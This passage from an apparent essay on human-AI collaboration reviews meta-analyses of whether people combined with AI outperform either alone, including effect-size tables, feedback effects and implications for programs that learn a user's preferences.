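Researchers have run many more experiments on joint decisions than on preference loops. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Its main baseline was the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, has 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, which is positive when the combination did better than the baseline.

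| Experiments | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis, all | People alone | +0.64 |
| 2024 analysis, all | Better of the two | −0.23 |
| 2024 analysis, people better than AI | Better of the two | +0.46 |
| 2024 analysis, AI better than people | Better of the two | −0.54 |
| 2026 analysis, all | People alone | +0.53 |
| 2026 analysis, all | Better of the two | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but they usually made the AI's results worse when the AI was better than they were. The asking model predicts the same pattern, since a person who makes the final decision lowers the value if p is smaller than q. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis.

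In one of these experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Following the AI in a random 78% of cases and the person in the rest would have been just as accurate. When the task was classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, at least one of the two would be right 95% of the time, so 90% is close to the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

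The averages slightly favor the baseline because it is the better of two measured results, and chance tends to inflate the higher one. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 independent observations, this would make the baseline about 0.08 standard deviations too high, which is too little to explain the whole loss. Results also varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in experiments from 2022 and 2023.

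The 2026 update makes it less likely that the loss was limited to older AI. However, only 171 of its 1,955 results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone. The others show whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) objects that most of the earlier experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. The average difference between the human–AI combination and the better of the human or AI alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17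 without it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Bayes factor for an effect of feedback was 2.36, which would raise an initial probability of 50% to only 70%. The evidence was stronger for experiments in which the AI also explained its answers, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the ones with feedback may have differed in other ways.

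### From shared decisions to a person's own taste

The negative average does not apply directly to a program that learns someone's taste. In most of the joint decisions, the task had a right answer and the AI had its own information about it. A photo program that starts without data can only guess which of two new pictures a person will prefer. Its q is 0.5, so anyone who chooses better than chance can help.

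The comparison matters more if the program has already learned from many other users. Suppose it can correctly guess which of two pictures a new user prefers 90% of the time. A user who agrees with their own earlier answers 80% of the time is right about 89% of the time, if their errors are random and equally likely for every pair. Following a single answer from this user would be slightly less accurate than following the program's guess. The baseline for such a loop should therefore include the program's best guess before it asks anything, just as the experiments on joint decisions should include the AI alone.

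A loop has an advantage over most joint decisions because random mistakes can average out over many answers before it reaches a result, but systematic mistakes remain a problem.

The way a loop divides the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, as they do in a preference loop, where the program generates the options and the person judges them. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and the benefit presumably depends on giving each part to whoever does it better.

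The feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend is possible for only some of the judgements people make in a loop. After a person picks a summary, the program could list the facts it leaves out, which might help them choose more carefully in the next round. The program has no such correction for someone who prefers the warmer photograph. They may regret the choice a week later, after the session has ended.
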